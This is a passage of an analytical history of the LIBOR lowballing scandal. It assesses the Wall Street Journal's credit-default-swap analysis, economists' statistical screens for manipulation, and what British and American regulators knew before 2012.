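Salmon wasn't the only sceptic. He named JPMorgan as another, though it was hardly a neutral one, having come fourth in the table.

Salmon thought it suspicious that the Journal's chart began in August 2007, because the method gave odd results for earlier dates. Before the crisis, LIBOR was less than 10 basis points above the market's proxy for a riskless rate. According to a calculation he quoted, subtracting the default premium from LIBOR in that period would have left a rate below the riskless one. For instance, if LIBOR was 8 basis points above the riskless rate and insurance cost 12, the method would have produced a gap of 4 basis points, even though hardly anyone suspected lowballing then.

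The error is only four basis points here, but it might have grown with the price of insurance. In this example, a fair premium for the loan is at most two thirds of the insurance price. If the same ratio held in the crisis, insurance at 150 basis points would justify a premium of 100, and Citigroup's gap in the earlier calculation would shrink from 87 to 37. These numbers are invented, so they show only how sensitive the result was. The Journal could have addressed the objection by starting its chart a year or two earlier.

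One likely source of such an error is the length of the insurance. The most heavily traded credit default swaps run for five years, and a bank that looks risky over five years can still seem a safe borrower until July. Salmon added that a bank's regular lenders might trust it more than the insurance market did, and might also reason that if Citigroup failed, they would have bigger problems than their loans to it.

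He also called it simplistic to treat LIBOR as a riskless rate plus a default premium. Michaud and Upper (2008), economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, gave this view some support. *What drives interbank rates?* found no close relationship between default risk and the premium in interbank rates, and identified shortages of cash as an important influence. But its evidence came from the LIBOR panel, and if banks were hiding their own risk, the concealment would make the relationship look weak. A later study, *Credit Risk, Liquidity, and Lies*, found that default risk and shortages of cash had both been important in different contexts.

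This objection does little to defend the banks, because leaving out the premium that lenders charge for tying up their cash makes the implied cost too low. Correcting that alone would have widened the Journal's gap. The mismatch in length is the more damaging criticism because it could have inflated every figure in the table.

### Commercial paper and an email at UBS

Finally, Salmon argued that the Journal didn't need to infer banks' borrowing costs, because banks borrowed real cash in the commercial paper market. He supposed that the reporters had avoided that market because it "wouldn't give them the answer" they wanted.

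The press analysis included an example from UBS. In mid-April the bank paid 2.85% to borrow dollars for three months by selling commercial paper, yet on April 16 it told the BBA that it could borrow dollars for the same period at 2.73%. This didn't prove that UBS had understated its rate, because LIBOR's definition was based on the rates other banks would offer, and a submitter could argue that buyers of commercial paper were different lenders.

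On May 21, a Journal reporter emailed UBS to ask why it was paying 12 basis points more for commercial paper than it was submitting for LIBOR. UBS had no public comment, but one senior manager privately gave another the real reason, which was that "the whole street was doing the same" and UBS had not wanted to stand out. The *Corrected Fourth Consolidated Amended Complaint* (2022), filed by another group of plaintiffs, quotes this exchange from UBS's later settlement with the US Department of Justice.

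The email shows that the Journal was right about UBS's motive, but it does not support the size of the Journal's estimate. The insurance method gave UBS an average gap of 42 basis points, three and a half times what the commercial paper showed. A single comparison in mid-April need not match an average over twelve weeks, but other evidence from actual borrowing also suggests a smaller figure. Brokers and banks' own funding desks told the New York Fed that many panel banks were bidding for money at up to 25 basis points above their submissions for the same tenor on the same day. An academic comparison with another bank rate, described by Gandel, put Citigroup's average understatement at 12 basis points and Barclays' at 8 for the year from August 2007.

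Rates on certificates of deposit, which banks sell to raise cash from outside investors, also suggest that LIBOR was too low. In *Further Results on a Black Swan in the Money Market*, published six days before the Journal's analysis, Taylor and Williams (2008) found that the three-month certificate rate had stayed above LIBOR since late March. The gap persisted into May, so LIBOR's jump on April 17 had probably not corrected the whole error.

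Another objection, made in April by the blog Calculated Risk (2008) in *LIBOR Unreliable?*, was that understating LIBOR made little sense for a bank because it would earn less on its own loans. Jeremy Siegel, a finance professor at Wharton, said that banks doing so for long would be "shooting themselves in the foot". Some banks did lose income this way, but that did not stop them. Barclays later admitted submitting rates that were too low, and in April 2008 one of its managers had conceded that the bank was arguably guilty of "being part of the pack". Barclays also had one of the smallest gaps in the Journal's table, so a small gap did not show that a bank's submissions were honest.

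Salmon concluded that the Journal had found a "marginally interesting intellectual conundrum" rather than a major scandal. He was wrong about the scandal, though his doubts about the method were mostly sound. The insurance comparison was good evidence that LIBOR was too low and that weak banks were submitting the same figures as strong ones. But the 87 basis points for Citigroup are not a reliable measure of any deliberate misreporting by the bank.

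The publicity also gave banks a new reason to keep their submissions close together. In June 2008 a UBS employee explained that the press now wrote about banks for submitting rates that were too low as well as too high, and that a manager wanted UBS in line with its competitors by Friday. From that month until April 2009, a period that included the collapse of Lehman Brothers, UBS's three-month dollar submissions were identical to the published LIBOR.

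Neither Peng nor the Journal discovered the traders' requests. A comparison with insurance prices could not have revealed a change of half a basis point for one day. Mollenkamp's April article did mention a report by two other economists at the Bank for International Settlements, who had warned that banks might submit false rates to profit from derivatives. Tim Bond, then a Barclays strategist, had said on television in 2008 that banks routinely misstated their rates. He told CNNMoney for *Libor tinkering was no secret on Wall Street* (2012) that the news of trading requests at his old bank had surprised even people who knew LIBOR was wrong.

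## How much could economists establish from public data?

The economists who later tested LIBOR had no better access to the banks than the Journal did. They had years of daily submissions from named banks and the prices of other loans, but no internal messages. Most of them relied on statistical screens, which search data for patterns that honest, independent people would rarely produce. Youle's doctoral thesis in economics, *Essays on Libor Manipulation* (2014), mentions earlier uses of the approach in sport and school testing. A failed screen gives an investigator a reason to look further, but whether it proves anything depends on how often honest behavior also fails it.

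### Too little disagreement

In August 2008, Abrantes-Metz, Kraten and two colleagues released *LIBOR Manipulation?*, which extended the Journal's comparison with insurance prices. It was the first academic screen of LIBOR, according to *How Far Can Screens Go in Distinguishing Explicit from Tacit Collusion?*, a later article by two of the four. The 2008 paper examined submissions from January 2007 to May 2008, mostly for one-month loans. It split the data at August 9, 2007, when the money markets began to seize up, and at April 17, 2008, when news of the BBA's review came out. It also compared LIBOR with other short-term rates, and each bank's submissions with its stock-market value.

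They sided with the sceptics on the Journal's main question, finding the evidence "inconsistent with an effective manipulation of the level" of LIBOR. But the individual submissions looked odd to them, especially before August 9, 2007. In the months before that date, the variance between banks on a given day was not statistically different from zero, so sixteen banks of different sizes and nationalities were submitting practically the same figure every day.

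Banks had little reason to hide their borrowing costs during this calm period. Youle argues that the panel banks then carried very similar risks, so their true borrowing costs would have been close together anyway.

The finding about the level is limited because the data stop in May 2008, before Lehman's failure and the widest gaps between LIBOR and other rates, and because the method, like the Journal's, was too coarse to reveal trader requests. Hou and Skeie add that manipulation can occur without producing the odd patterns in this study, and that the patterns may have other causes.

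### How honest banks come to agree

On a hypothetical morning in early 2007, borrowing dollars for three months costs about 5.36%, and all sixteen banks submit honest estimates. Thirteen of them don't need three-month money, so their submitters ask the brokers, who all put the market at 5.36%. The other three have just received offers at 5.355%, 5.360% and 5.365%. Fourteen submissions are therefore 5.360%, one is half a basis point lower and one is half a basis point higher, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.18 basis points.

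A cartel that had agreed on 5.360%, but let two members submit different rates to avoid suspicion, would have produced the same sixteen figures as banks that had not colluded. No calculation on the submissions alone could distinguish the two cases. An investigator would need other evidence, such as records of which banks had borrowed or whom the submitters had called.

Copying has the same effect without any brokers. A submitter with no new information could simply repeat the previous day's most common answer.

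Thin trading makes submissions sticky as well as similar. If a bank sees a fresh price on only three mornings in five and otherwise repeats its previous submission, its submission will stay the same at least 40% of the time. Youle found that 41% of three-month dollar submissions between January 2005 and January 2011 were unchanged from the day before, and 62% in the last sixteen months of that period, although related market rates moved daily. Some tests for collusion treat this stickiness as suspicious because a real borrowing cost should move with the market. But Hou and Skeie recount that on September 3, 2007 the newsletter Wrightson ICAP, perhaps the first publication to report that LIBOR looked low, attributed the low rate to sticky submissions and a shortage of loans between banks.

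### The edge of the counted eight

Snider and Youle ran a more specific test in *Does the LIBOR Reflect Banks' Borrowing Costs?*, first drafted in April 2010, two years before the Barclays settlement. They looked for trading motives, which most of the public discussion had neglected.

Their idea follows from the trimming. In the earlier invented example, suppose that a bank with an honest figure of 5.320% wants a lower LIBOR, and that the fourth-lowest figure among the other fifteen banks is 5.305%. Lowering its submission to 5.305% reduces LIBOR by an eighth of the change, or 0.19 basis points. If the bank goes lower still, Thomson Reuters discards its submission and counts the other bank's 5.305% instead, so LIBOR falls no further. A submission of 5.250% would have the same effect on LIBOR as 5.305% but would be easier to notice, so the bank does best to stop exactly at the edge of the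 range that counts.

A bank that wants a higher rate should likewise stop at the fourth-highest of the other submissions. A bank worried about its reputation wants to avoid standing out, but it has no particular reason to match the fourth-highest or the fourth-lowest, because nobody judged banks by such ties.

Honest submissions also cluster, so Snider and Youle needed to estimate how many would fall near the edge without manipulation. They predicted each bank's submission from all the banks' recent submissions, using a vector autoregression, a statistical model that allows for similar banks moving together. If Citigroup's borrowing costs usually track JPMorgan's, and JPMorgan is usually fourth, the model predicts that Citigroup will be near the edge, but not that it will follow whichever bank happens to be fourth that day.

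Snider and Youle then compared the predicted and actual shares of submissions that were up to one basis point below the fourth-lowest of the other banks' submissions. If banks were deliberately stopping at that level, fewer submissions than predicted should fall just below it.

| Three-month dollar submissions | Predicted just below the edge | Actually just below the edge |
|---|---|---|
| January 2005 to July 2007 | 14.1% | 6.7% |
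| August 2007 to August 2008 | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| September 2008 to January 2009 | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| February to September 2009 | 7.8% | 6.2% |
| October 2009 to January 2011 | 10.8% | 10.7% |

The shortfall is statistically significant in every period except the last. Many submissions that the model predicted would fall just below the edge were on or just above it. In the early periods, almost every bank failed the test individually. Different banks seemed to be pushing in opposite directions at the same time, and the groups kept changing. Youle therefore doubts that there was a single large cartel and thinks uncoordinated manipulation, with occasional cooperation, is more likely.

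Youle estimates from simulations that such strong results imply an average error in LIBOR of more than half a basis point, and "over a trillion dollars of contract mispricing". The trillion-dollar figure is hard to interpret as money gained and lost, because half a basis point on $300 trillion is $15 billion a year.

The test would miss much of what traders did. Connolly's request at Deutsche Bank was not meant to reach an edge. The Barclays traders who wanted their bank's figure out of the average were aiming past the edge, which was sensible because the bank had to submit before it knew where the edge would be.

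Copying can also cause a false alarm in this test. Suppose all sixteen banks copy one another and submit 5.360%. Every bank then ties with the fourth-lowest of the others, so none is below the lower edge. The model's predictions are not rounded, so they might run from 5.3592% to 5.3608%, and among any sixteen different figures, four are always below that edge. The test would therefore show four fewer submissions below the edge than predicted, as if banks had deliberately stopped there, even though no bank was trying to benefit a trade. It would also show four fewer above the upper edge, as if banks were pushing the rate up too.

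This problem could be serious in the real data. About 65% of submissions were whole basis points and another 25% were half points, so ties were common. Youle allowed for rounding by counting submissions within several distances of the edge, ranging from half a basis point to two, but a tie is counted on the same side whatever the distance. The result was also strongest before August 2007, when the banks agreed most closely. Copying may explain part of the result, including the apparent pushing in both directions.

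### How often an honest bank fails

Snider and Youle did measure one kind of false alarm. They simulated a panel on which twelve banks sometimes manipulated the rate and four never did, and ran the test on one bank of each kind. With 250 days of data and a motive to shade submissions by up to about four basis points, the manipulating bank failed 46% of the time and the honest bank 22%. With 500 days, the figures were 60% and 29%. (Youle's text claims that the test catches a strongly motivated manipulator 97% to 100% of the time, but the table of results shows 40% to 60%.)

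The honest bank should have failed the test only 5% of the time, but it failed more often because manipulators sometimes matched its figure. If an honest bank happens to have the fourth-lowest figure, the manipulators aim for that figure and tie with it, and the test cannot distinguish the honest bank from the manipulators.

If the 250-day rates applied to the whole panel, five or six of the twelve manipulators would fail on average, along with about one of the four honest banks. A manipulator is roughly twice as likely to fail as an honest bank, so a failure should only double the odds that a particular bank was cheating. That is enough evidence to ask the bank for its emails, but far too little to fine it.

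### Loans inferred from payments

Records of actual loans would have been a better check on the level of LIBOR, but there was no public register of three-month loans between banks. In a June 2012 draft for the New York Fed, Dennis Kuo, David Skeie and James Vickery compared LIBOR submissions with banks' bids in the Federal Reserve's loan auctions and with loans they inferred from payment records. According to Youle, submissions were 10 to 30 basis points below these measures just after the failures of Bear Stearns and Lehman, but the difference was not statistically significant at other times.

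The payment records came from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large transfers. They are not public, so most outsiders could not have made this comparison. Kuo, Skeie and colleagues (2013) explain the method in *Identifying Term Interbank Loans from Fedwire Payments Data*. A computer program searches for a payment from one bank to another and a slightly larger payment back on a later date. If bank A sends bank B $100 million and receives $100,707,777.78 after 91 days, the difference is interest at 2.80% on the market's 360-day year. If B returns $100,710,000, the implied rate is about 2.809%. Banks generally agreed rates in whole basis points, so the program rejects that pair.

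This filter removes many coincidences but also some real loans. When Kuo and colleagues tested their filters on known loans from a broker, the filters removed about 30% of them. The program also misses loans that banks settled through another payment system, and it can list a bank as the borrower when the bank was only acting as an agent. Kuo and colleagues therefore use the results to describe the whole market and draw no conclusions about any single firm.

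Other researchers found much larger errors in a related program. *Challenges in identifying interbank loans* reports that, on average, 81% of the transactions the program identified were false positives, and that the program missed 23% of the real loans. That test covered federal funds, a narrower class of loans between institutions with accounts at the Federal Reserve, so the error rates do not carry over directly to three-month loans. Kuo and colleagues defend their own program by noting that the rates it inferred for the period before the crisis clustered tightly around LIBOR, whereas randomly matched payments would have produced widely scattered rates.

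Economists also had few loans to study when the evidence mattered most. In the eight weeks after Lehman's failure, the number of inferred three-month loans was more than 90% below its pre-crisis level, according to the industry publication Finadium. The remaining loans may have gone to the strongest banks, or to banks desperate enough to pay any rate. Either way, they are a poor guide to what a typical panel bank would have paid.

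Economists could also compare LIBOR with an anonymous survey. In June 2008 the broker ICAP launched the New York Funding Rate, which began with at least 24 contributors and published their figures without names, so they could give high answers without embarrassment. Bonaldi reports that LIBOR averaged no more than 1.5 basis points below this rate in the months before Lehman failed. The gap then widened sharply and stayed wide for at least a year. One would expect this if banks became much more afraid of publicity after Lehman failed, but it also suggests that lowballing had little effect on the average in the summer of 2008, unless the anonymous contributors were taking their answers from LIBOR.

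The New York survey asked contributors about a representative bank, whereas LIBOR asked them about their own. Hou and Skeie mention that most bankers may believe their own bank is safer than average, which would make LIBOR too low without any lying. But this overconfidence should have affected LIBOR in July as much as in October, so it cannot easily explain a gap that opened after Lehman collapsed.

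Estimates of how far LIBOR was off depend heavily on what it is compared with. LIBOR looked 10 to 40 basis points too low compared with brokers' quotes for dollar deposits from August 2007 to mid-2011. Kuo, Skeie and Vickery used a different comparison and found no significant difference for long parts of that period. The measures agree best about the weeks after Lehman's failure, when LIBOR was probably tens of basis points too low.

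### Reading motives from the submissions

In a newer study, Bonaldi tries to avoid choosing a comparison by using only the submissions. In the model, a bank with a trading motive distorts its submission most when its borrowing cost is near the middle of the panel, and not at all when it is sure to be excluded from the average. This makes the distribution of its submissions lopsided, so their mean and median differ. Fear of looking weak lowers all the bank's submissions equally. In one simulation, adding a reputation motive of 30 basis points lowered every submission by exactly 30 and left the shape of the distribution unchanged.

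Bonaldi can therefore attribute lopsided submissions to trading, and the remaining differences between banks' averages to reputation. But this works only if a bank's true borrowing costs have the same mean and median. If an honest bank paid unusually high rates on a few bad days, its submissions would be lopsided too, and the model would wrongly attribute this to trading.

Bonaldi finds no sign of manipulation before September 2007, the period for which Snider and Youle's test gave its strongest result. The second chapter of Youle's thesis offers a way to reconcile these results. It finds that LIBOR was largely accurate before the crisis, when banks' submissions were so close together that manipulators could move the rate very little. Banks could therefore have tried to manipulate the rate often, with little effect.

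The disagreement about the crisis is harder to resolve. Youle estimates that trading motives alone made LIBOR about eight basis points too low after 2007, using a model that controls for reputation but does not measure it. Bonaldi, whose model includes both motives, attributes most of the error to reputation. Both used the same banks' submissions. Their shared finding that LIBOR was too low is more convincing than either's explanation for it.

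### The banks that failed and the banks that paid

By early 2014 the most prominent banks to have settled with regulators were Barclays, UBS, Royal Bank of Scotland and Rabobank. None of these studies would have identified that group. Snider and Youle's test implicated nearly the whole panel, and the payment records were not enough to judge any one bank. *The manipulation of LIBOR and related interest rates* (Braml, 2016) used credit default swaps to calculate a theoretical LIBOR and found inconsistencies at Barclays and HSBC, but HSBC was not among the four. Neither was Citigroup, which had the widest gap in the Journal's analysis.

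*Financial Market Misconduct and Public Enforcement*, a study by Gandhi and colleagues of submissions from 2001 to 2012, comes closest to matching regulators' findings. They found signs of both trading and reputation motives, with stronger evidence for the banks that regulators eventually penalized. Bonaldi explains that they related banks' stock returns to changes in LIBOR and to the banks' own submissions. If a bank's shares tend to rise with LIBOR, the bank probably gains from a higher rate and has a reason to submit high figures. This is a rough guide at best, because a share price reflects the whole bank's position, while a trader's request served one desk. The stronger evidence for penalized banks is also a difference between groups, so it does not show that the method could have identified individual guilty banks.

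The penalties don't establish which banks were honest, either. Hou and Skeie reviewed the research in 2014 and concluded that statistical evidence of wrongdoing was still hard to establish, and that the banks' internal messages were decisive in showing intent. A bank that failed a statistical screen but paid no fine may have been innocent, or its traders may have made their requests in person rather than in writing.

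## What did the overseers know before 2012, and why did they not check?

Economists had to work from published figures, but officials could call the banks and did so almost daily during the crisis. By the end of April 2008, staff at both the Financial Services Authority and the New York Fed had heard a Barclays employee admit that the bank's LIBOR submissions were too low. Neither agency opened an investigation of Barclays that spring.

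### What the British regulator heard

After Barclays settled in 2012, it told Parliament that it had raised LIBOR with its regulator, the Financial Services Authority, 13 times between December 2007 and September 2008. The Authority's chairman then asked its internal auditors to find out what staff had known. They searched 17 million documents and emails, read the roughly 97,000 containing "IBOR", and interviewed 20 people. For January 2007 to May 2009, they found 74 sets of communications that referred to lowballing or could be read as doing so. Of these, 26 referred to it directly.

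The first warning came on September 5, 2007, when supervisors noted at a meeting that three-month sterling LIBOR was out of line with other rates. By October the Bank of England was reporting in its market updates, which the regulator's staff received, that banks were keeping their figures low. By December it was also reporting that banks did this because they feared "being revealed as an outlier". Later warnings were more specific.

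| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| December 6, 2007 | Barclays' compliance staff telephone about other banks' dollar submissions | A supervisor emails back part of a 2002 newsletter; nobody makes a note of the call |
| March 27, 2008 | A Barclays manager says that banks, "including ourselves", will keep their heads down | The summary of the call leaves this out |
| April 1, 2008 | A bank outside the panel complains that LIBOR is at least 25 basis points too low and suggests an investigation | A month later, the regulator tells it to ask the BBA |
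| April 17, 2008 | The same Barclays manager calls the bank "clean in principle" but part of the pack | The summary leaves this out |
| April 22 to 25, 2008 | The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, asks about false reporting | Staff agree to follow the BBA's review and not to invite the CFTC to join in |
| November 5, 2008 | The Office of Fair Trading, the British competition authority, says it may look at LIBOR | The regulator's chief executive discourages it |

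The auditors thought the two calls from the Barclays manager were the clearest evidence that a particular bank was lowballing. The regulator's chairman and chief executive received a summary of the March call, but they could learn from it only that some people thought LIBOR was "too low" and that the method of calculation might be distorting it. The supervisors had called to find out whether Barclays was running short of cash, and they wrote down what they learned about that. In October 2007 the team responsible for Barclays had four staff and half of a manager's time.

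In February 2008 an analyst made a rough check and noticed that one panel bank had submitted a one-year dollar rate 5 basis points below what it was offering to pay investors for one-year money. The analyst treated this mainly as a sign that banks were reluctant to pay for longer loans. A director asked for a meeting about the analyst's note, but the auditors found no evidence that the meeting took place. The auditors also warned that the comparison relied on debatable assumptions and that a gap of 5 basis points was small.

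The staff had an innocent explanation for most of what they heard. Weak banks were paying more to borrow than strong ones, so a weak bank might pay more than LIBOR and conclude that the panel was lying. The staff read the April 1 complaint this way because it came from a small bank. The auditors replied that people mostly reported LIBOR as too low and rarely as too high, which should have made somebody ask whether thin trading was the only problem. This is a fair point but not decisive, since a bank that could borrow below LIBOR had little reason to complain.

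The auditors reported that none of the 97,000 documents mentioned manipulation by traders. They can't have counted the 2002 newsletter, which described banks colluding over LIBOR to benefit a futures position as a possible example of market abuse. The regulator had therefore considered a version of the traders' misconduct five years before the crisis, but nothing in its files suggests that anyone looked for it.

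In the Independent article *Watchdog knew banks were fixing Libor for three years*, Moore (2013) interpreted the Financial Services Authority's internal audit more harshly than the auditors did. "Knew" is accurate for the supervisors who took the Barclays calls, but too strong for most of the people who received a market update with a line about LIBOR. The auditors concluded that the regulator should have considered lowballing, especially from April 2008, and that earlier inquiries might have ended its cases several months sooner. In the Financial Services Authority's *FSA Internal Audit review of LIBOR Management Response* (2013), its executives accepted the findings but said the findings raised a question about "the limits of feasible supervisory oversight".

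### Two reassuring studies

People who wanted to believe that LIBOR was sound could cite two international institutions. In March 2008, before the Journal's first article, the Bank for International Settlements published *Interbank rate fixings during the recent turmoil* (Gyntelberg and Wooldridge, 2008), which described both motives for a false submission. Gyntelberg and Wooldridge also recognized that publishing each bank's figure could deter lying as well as encourage it, because customers would notice if a bank dealt at rates different from those it submitted.

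A comparison of LIBOR with similar rates before and after August 9, 2007 showed that it rose relative to the domestic rate in Australian dollars, Canadian dollars and yen, partly because the big international banks on its panels had larger losses on American mortgages. In US dollars, LIBOR fell relative to similar rates. A rate set in Singapore went from level with LIBOR to 2 basis points above it, and a New York broker's rate went from 1 basis point below to 7 above.

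Gyntelberg and Wooldridge accepted that the dollar figures were consistent with banks hiding their weakness, but found "little evidence" that a majority had done so. One of their reasons was that many of the same banks also submitted rates for euro LIBOR, which showed no distortion. But European banks were especially short of dollars, so they had more weakness to hide in that currency.

Another reason came from the futures market in Chicago, where commercial traders, a group that includes banks, had sold more futures than they had bought. The study says that they would have gained from a lower LIBOR, whereas LIBOR rose. This seems to be the wrong way round. The price of a Eurodollar future is 100 minus the interest rate, so a trader who has sold futures gains when LIBOR rises. (LIBOR had obvious reasons to rise in August 2007, so the correction isn't evidence of manipulation either.)

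They also drew 5,000 random samples a day from the banks' submissions and averaged each one, a technique called the bootstrap. These averages did not differ significantly from LIBOR. This is good evidence that dropping the extreme figures did not distort the average, but the test cannot detect an error that all the banks share, because every sample contains it.

Readers interpreted the study differently. *Doubts on LIBOR*, a blog post from the day after the Journal's April article, quoted the passage on the dollar's odd behavior. In May, Bloomberg wrongly reported that the Bank for International Settlements had said some lenders were manipulating their rates. The regulator's auditors counted the study among the evidence that LIBOR was out of line, but not because of dishonesty. The study's conclusion supports the auditors' view, but its data support the blog post at least as well.

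The International Monetary Fund was more confident. The auditors quote its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2008, which judged that dollar LIBOR was still "an accurate measure" of what a typical creditworthy bank paid for new unsecured loans. The Fund noted that LIBOR differed little from the anonymous New York survey run by the broker ICAP. This was true in August, when the British regulator received a draft, but out of date by the time the report appeared. On September 25, a Bank of England market note reported that three-month dollar LIBOR was at times almost 50 basis points below the survey, compared with 1 basis point a fortnight earlier.

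### The BBA examines its own rate

The BBA began its review in April 2008 by asking the panel banks in writing to make sure they could borrow at the rates they submitted. A spokesman said at the time that the BBA did not think anybody was deliberately manipulating the figures. According to the regulator's minutes of a meeting on April 28, the banks had told the BBA not to "rock the markets" by changing the process substantially.

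The regulator's staff were blunter in private than in public. On May 22 they told the BBA that their central concern was that some banks' submissions did not reflect what the banks paid to borrow, and they asked for checks that could catch several banks submitting low figures together. When a draft of the BBA's paper arrived in June, one staff member complained that it did "not even mention" the possibility that most of the panel banks were submitting figures below their true borrowing costs.

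The published results were modest. On May 30 the BBA left every panel unchanged. Its consultation paper of June 10 was mainly about what it called misunderstandings of LIBOR. The paper admitted that a high submission could carry a stigma, but did not say whether the BBA had found any lowballing. Market participants told the Bank of England that the review was a "damp squib". In August the BBA reported that respondents to the consultation considered LIBOR "fundamentally robust and accurate". In December it announced two new subcommittees, one for setting the rate and one for oversight, and a disciplinary procedure. The regulator's staff were "reasonably impressed" with these plans, but asked the BBA to remove a reference to the regulator.

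None of this required a bank to produce a record of a loan. The auditors also found no evidence that the regulator had told the BBA what Barclays had said, or that the BBA had told the regulator about any individual bank.

### The New York Fed's calls

Barclays told American officials much the same. The New York Fed said in a statement quoted by the Associated Press (2012) that it had received "occasional anecdotal reports from Barclays of problems with LIBOR" after the crisis began in late 2007, and had asked Barclays more about them after Bear Stearns failed. *New York Fed Says It Knew Barclays Underreported Libor* (2012) reports, from the Fed's own statement, that a Barclays employee told a New York Fed staff member in April 2008 that the bank was under-reporting "to avoid the stigma associated with being an outlier", and that he thought other banks were doing it too. The New York Fed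 (2012) published the transcripts in July 2012, with a warning that Barclays had supplied them and that it could not vouch for their accuracy.

The New York Fed acted on what it heard. On June 1, 2008, its president, Timothy Geithner, emailed Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England. The news site ForexLive describes the attached memo as recommendations for "enhancing the credibility of LIBOR". They included a larger dollar panel, a requirement that banks' auditors attest to the accuracy of submissions, and steps to remove the incentive to misreport. If the BBA had adopted the auditing requirement, auditors would have had to compare submissions with a bank's records.

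The Bank of England said in *Further information and correspondence in relation to the BBA Libor Review* (2012) that it had worked closely with the New York Fed and the British regulator on the review. But King told MPs that the Fed had not passed on what it had heard about Barclays, according to Central Banking's *NY Fed failed to share Libor low-balling fears with BoE, says King*. If so, he received a list of remedies without the admission that made them urgent. The Bank's own market updates, however, had been reporting for months that banks were suspected of keeping their figures low. The British regulator's auditors found no sign that Geithner's email had reached the regulator.

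Randy Neugebauer, a Republican congressman who led a House oversight subcommittee, took up the matter in July 2012. CNNMoney's *N.Y. Fed asked Barclays about Libor in '08* (2012) reports that his letter to the Fed cited 12 contacts with Barclays about its submissions. In a second letter, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Congress Prods N.Y. Fed for More LIBOR Info* (2012), he said the Fed's papers showed it had known some institutions were "not posting honest LIBOR rates". The Fed defended itself by saying it had shared its analysis and suggestions with the British authorities, who were responsible for LIBOR.

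### Did officials ask for lower rates?

A more serious accusation is that British officials wanted banks to submit low figures. It rests largely on a phone call on October 29, 2008, between Paul Tucker, then in charge of markets at the Bank of England, and Bob Diamond, who ran Barclays' investment bank. Earlier that month the government had rescued several of Barclays' rivals, and people in Whitehall wanted to know why Barclays' submissions were so high.

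Diamond wrote a note of the call, and Barclays released the note in July 2012. It was quoted by the Spectator journalist Isabel Hardman as recording Tucker's remark that it "did not always need to be the case" that Barclays appeared as high as it had recently. Diamond told MPs that he had not taken this as an instruction. He passed the message to a senior colleague, Jerry del Missier, who did take it as one and had the submitters lower their figures. In its 2012 decision against Barclays, the regulator concluded that the Bank of England had given no such instruction and that the message had changed as it went down the chain of command.

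Tucker gave evidence on July 9, 2012. ForexLive's *Tucker Says No Government Minister Leaned On Him Over Libor* reports him saying that he had kept no note of the call because of the crisis, that the key line in Diamond's note gave the "wrong impression", and that he had not known of any manipulation by banks. He explained that he had been worried about Barclays' real borrowing. A bank that pays more than it needs to borrow makes lenders nervous, and if it bargains harder, its honest submissions fall too. Diamond did not contradict him. GlobalCapital's *In Defense Of Tucker* says Diamond praised Tucker to the committee, although some of Diamond's advisers had reportedly wanted him to present the call as a nod and a wink.

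According to the note, Diamond also asked Tucker to pass on the message that not all banks' quotes reflected real transactions. When David Ruffley MP pressed him on this, in the transcript in Ruffley's *David questions Deputy Governor of Bank of England* (2012), Tucker said he had understood the remark to be about what banks would have to pay when they came to borrow, not about cheating. ForexLive's *Tucker Chaired Nov 2007 Meeting At Which Libor Rigging Was Discussed* suggests that he should have known better, but the minutes of that meeting record only that several members thought LIBOR was below the rates at which banks were trading. Tucker had heard doubts about LIBOR's accuracy, which many people then put down to thin trading.

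The House of Commons Treasury Committee largely took Tucker's side in August 2012. It thought Barclays had needed no hint to lowball, and criticized him sharply only for the missing note, according to ForexLive's *UK TSC* (2012). Barclays had already been lowballing for more than a year before the call, which supports the committee's view that it needed no hint.

George Osborne, the Chancellor, had already suggested that members of the previous government were involved, which Ed Balls, one of its ministers, denied. The claim came up again in April 2017, when the BBC's *Panorama* broadcast a recording from the day of the Tucker call. In it, a Barclays manager told a submitter that the government and the Bank of England were putting serious pressure on Barclays to lower its submissions. The submitter objected that this would mean submitting less than a realistic rate. The BBC journalist Andy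 Verity later argued that central banks and governments had pushed for lower rates more widely, and MPs including David Davis and John McDonnell took up the case. The Bank of England replied to *Panorama* that LIBOR had not been regulated at the time and that it had voluntarily helped the criminal investigation.

The recording is strong evidence of what Barclays' staff believed and were told to do, but much weaker evidence of what Tucker said, because the manager had not been on the call with him. There is no recording or independent note of that call, only Diamond's and Tucker's accounts, and both men denied that there was an instruction. An official may still have wanted Barclays to look less desperate without thinking hard about how a submitter would achieve that.

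### Why nobody checked

No one was responsible for checking LIBOR submissions. Submitting to LIBOR was not a regulated activity, so the regulator's lawyers advised in May 2008 that complaints should go to the BBA. But the regulator did supervise the banks themselves, as an official in its enforcement division had pointed out to the CFTC that April. A colleague suggested visiting any bank whose submissions had jumped after the BBA announced its review, but no one did. The regulator later punished Barclays under general principles of conduct that had been in force all along, so it could have asked banks about their submissions even though it had no duty to check them.

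The BBA had some duty to act, but also a strong reason not to. In May 2008, one of the regulator's officials wrote that the BBA might have to carry out its threat to drop a bank from a panel in order to be believed. To do so, the trade association would have had to announce during a banking panic that one of its own members had lied about how cheaply it could borrow.

The documents also show a fear of making the crisis worse. On January 12, 2009, the regulator's chief executive wrote to the Office of Fair Trading that the BBA had recently reviewed LIBOR and that, "more importantly", announcing an investigation might have consequences for financial stability. The worry was reasonable, since a bank that suddenly submitted its true borrowing cost might have frightened its lenders. The auditors asked managers whether they had turned a blind eye for this reason, and the managers said no. The auditors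 also noted that the regulator was by then helping the CFTC obtain information from banks, but that help was not public, and the chief executive's concern was specifically about announcing an investigation. The Office of Fair Trading had also asked whether there had been any complaints about how LIBOR was set. The reply mentioned a bank that had failed to pass on an interest rate cut to its customers, but left out the complaint of April 1.

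Overseers often had no loan to check a submission against. In March 2008 the Barclays manager asked, if transactions weren't really going on, "what is the right LIBOR?" No inspector could have answered him for a nine-month loan in a frozen market. But the Bank of England's contacts could often see what particular banks were bidding. The Bank wrote in a June 2008 market update that three panel banks had recently raised their submissions to the levels they had been paying, and that perhaps the BBA had spoken to them. An official with that information could at least have asked those banks about their earlier figures.

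The CFTC had fewer doubts about its authority. It believed its law against false reporting applied worldwide, and it oversaw Chicago futures contracts that settled on LIBOR. In June 2008 it went back to the British regulator with the Journal's analysis. The regulator's banking staff drafted a note on the analysis's flaws but seem never to have sent it. In September the CFTC asked the BBA for information. The answer took almost five months, partly because the BBA wanted the request to come through the British regulator, and the draft reply cited the reassuring studies by the Bank for International Settlements and the International Monetary Fund.

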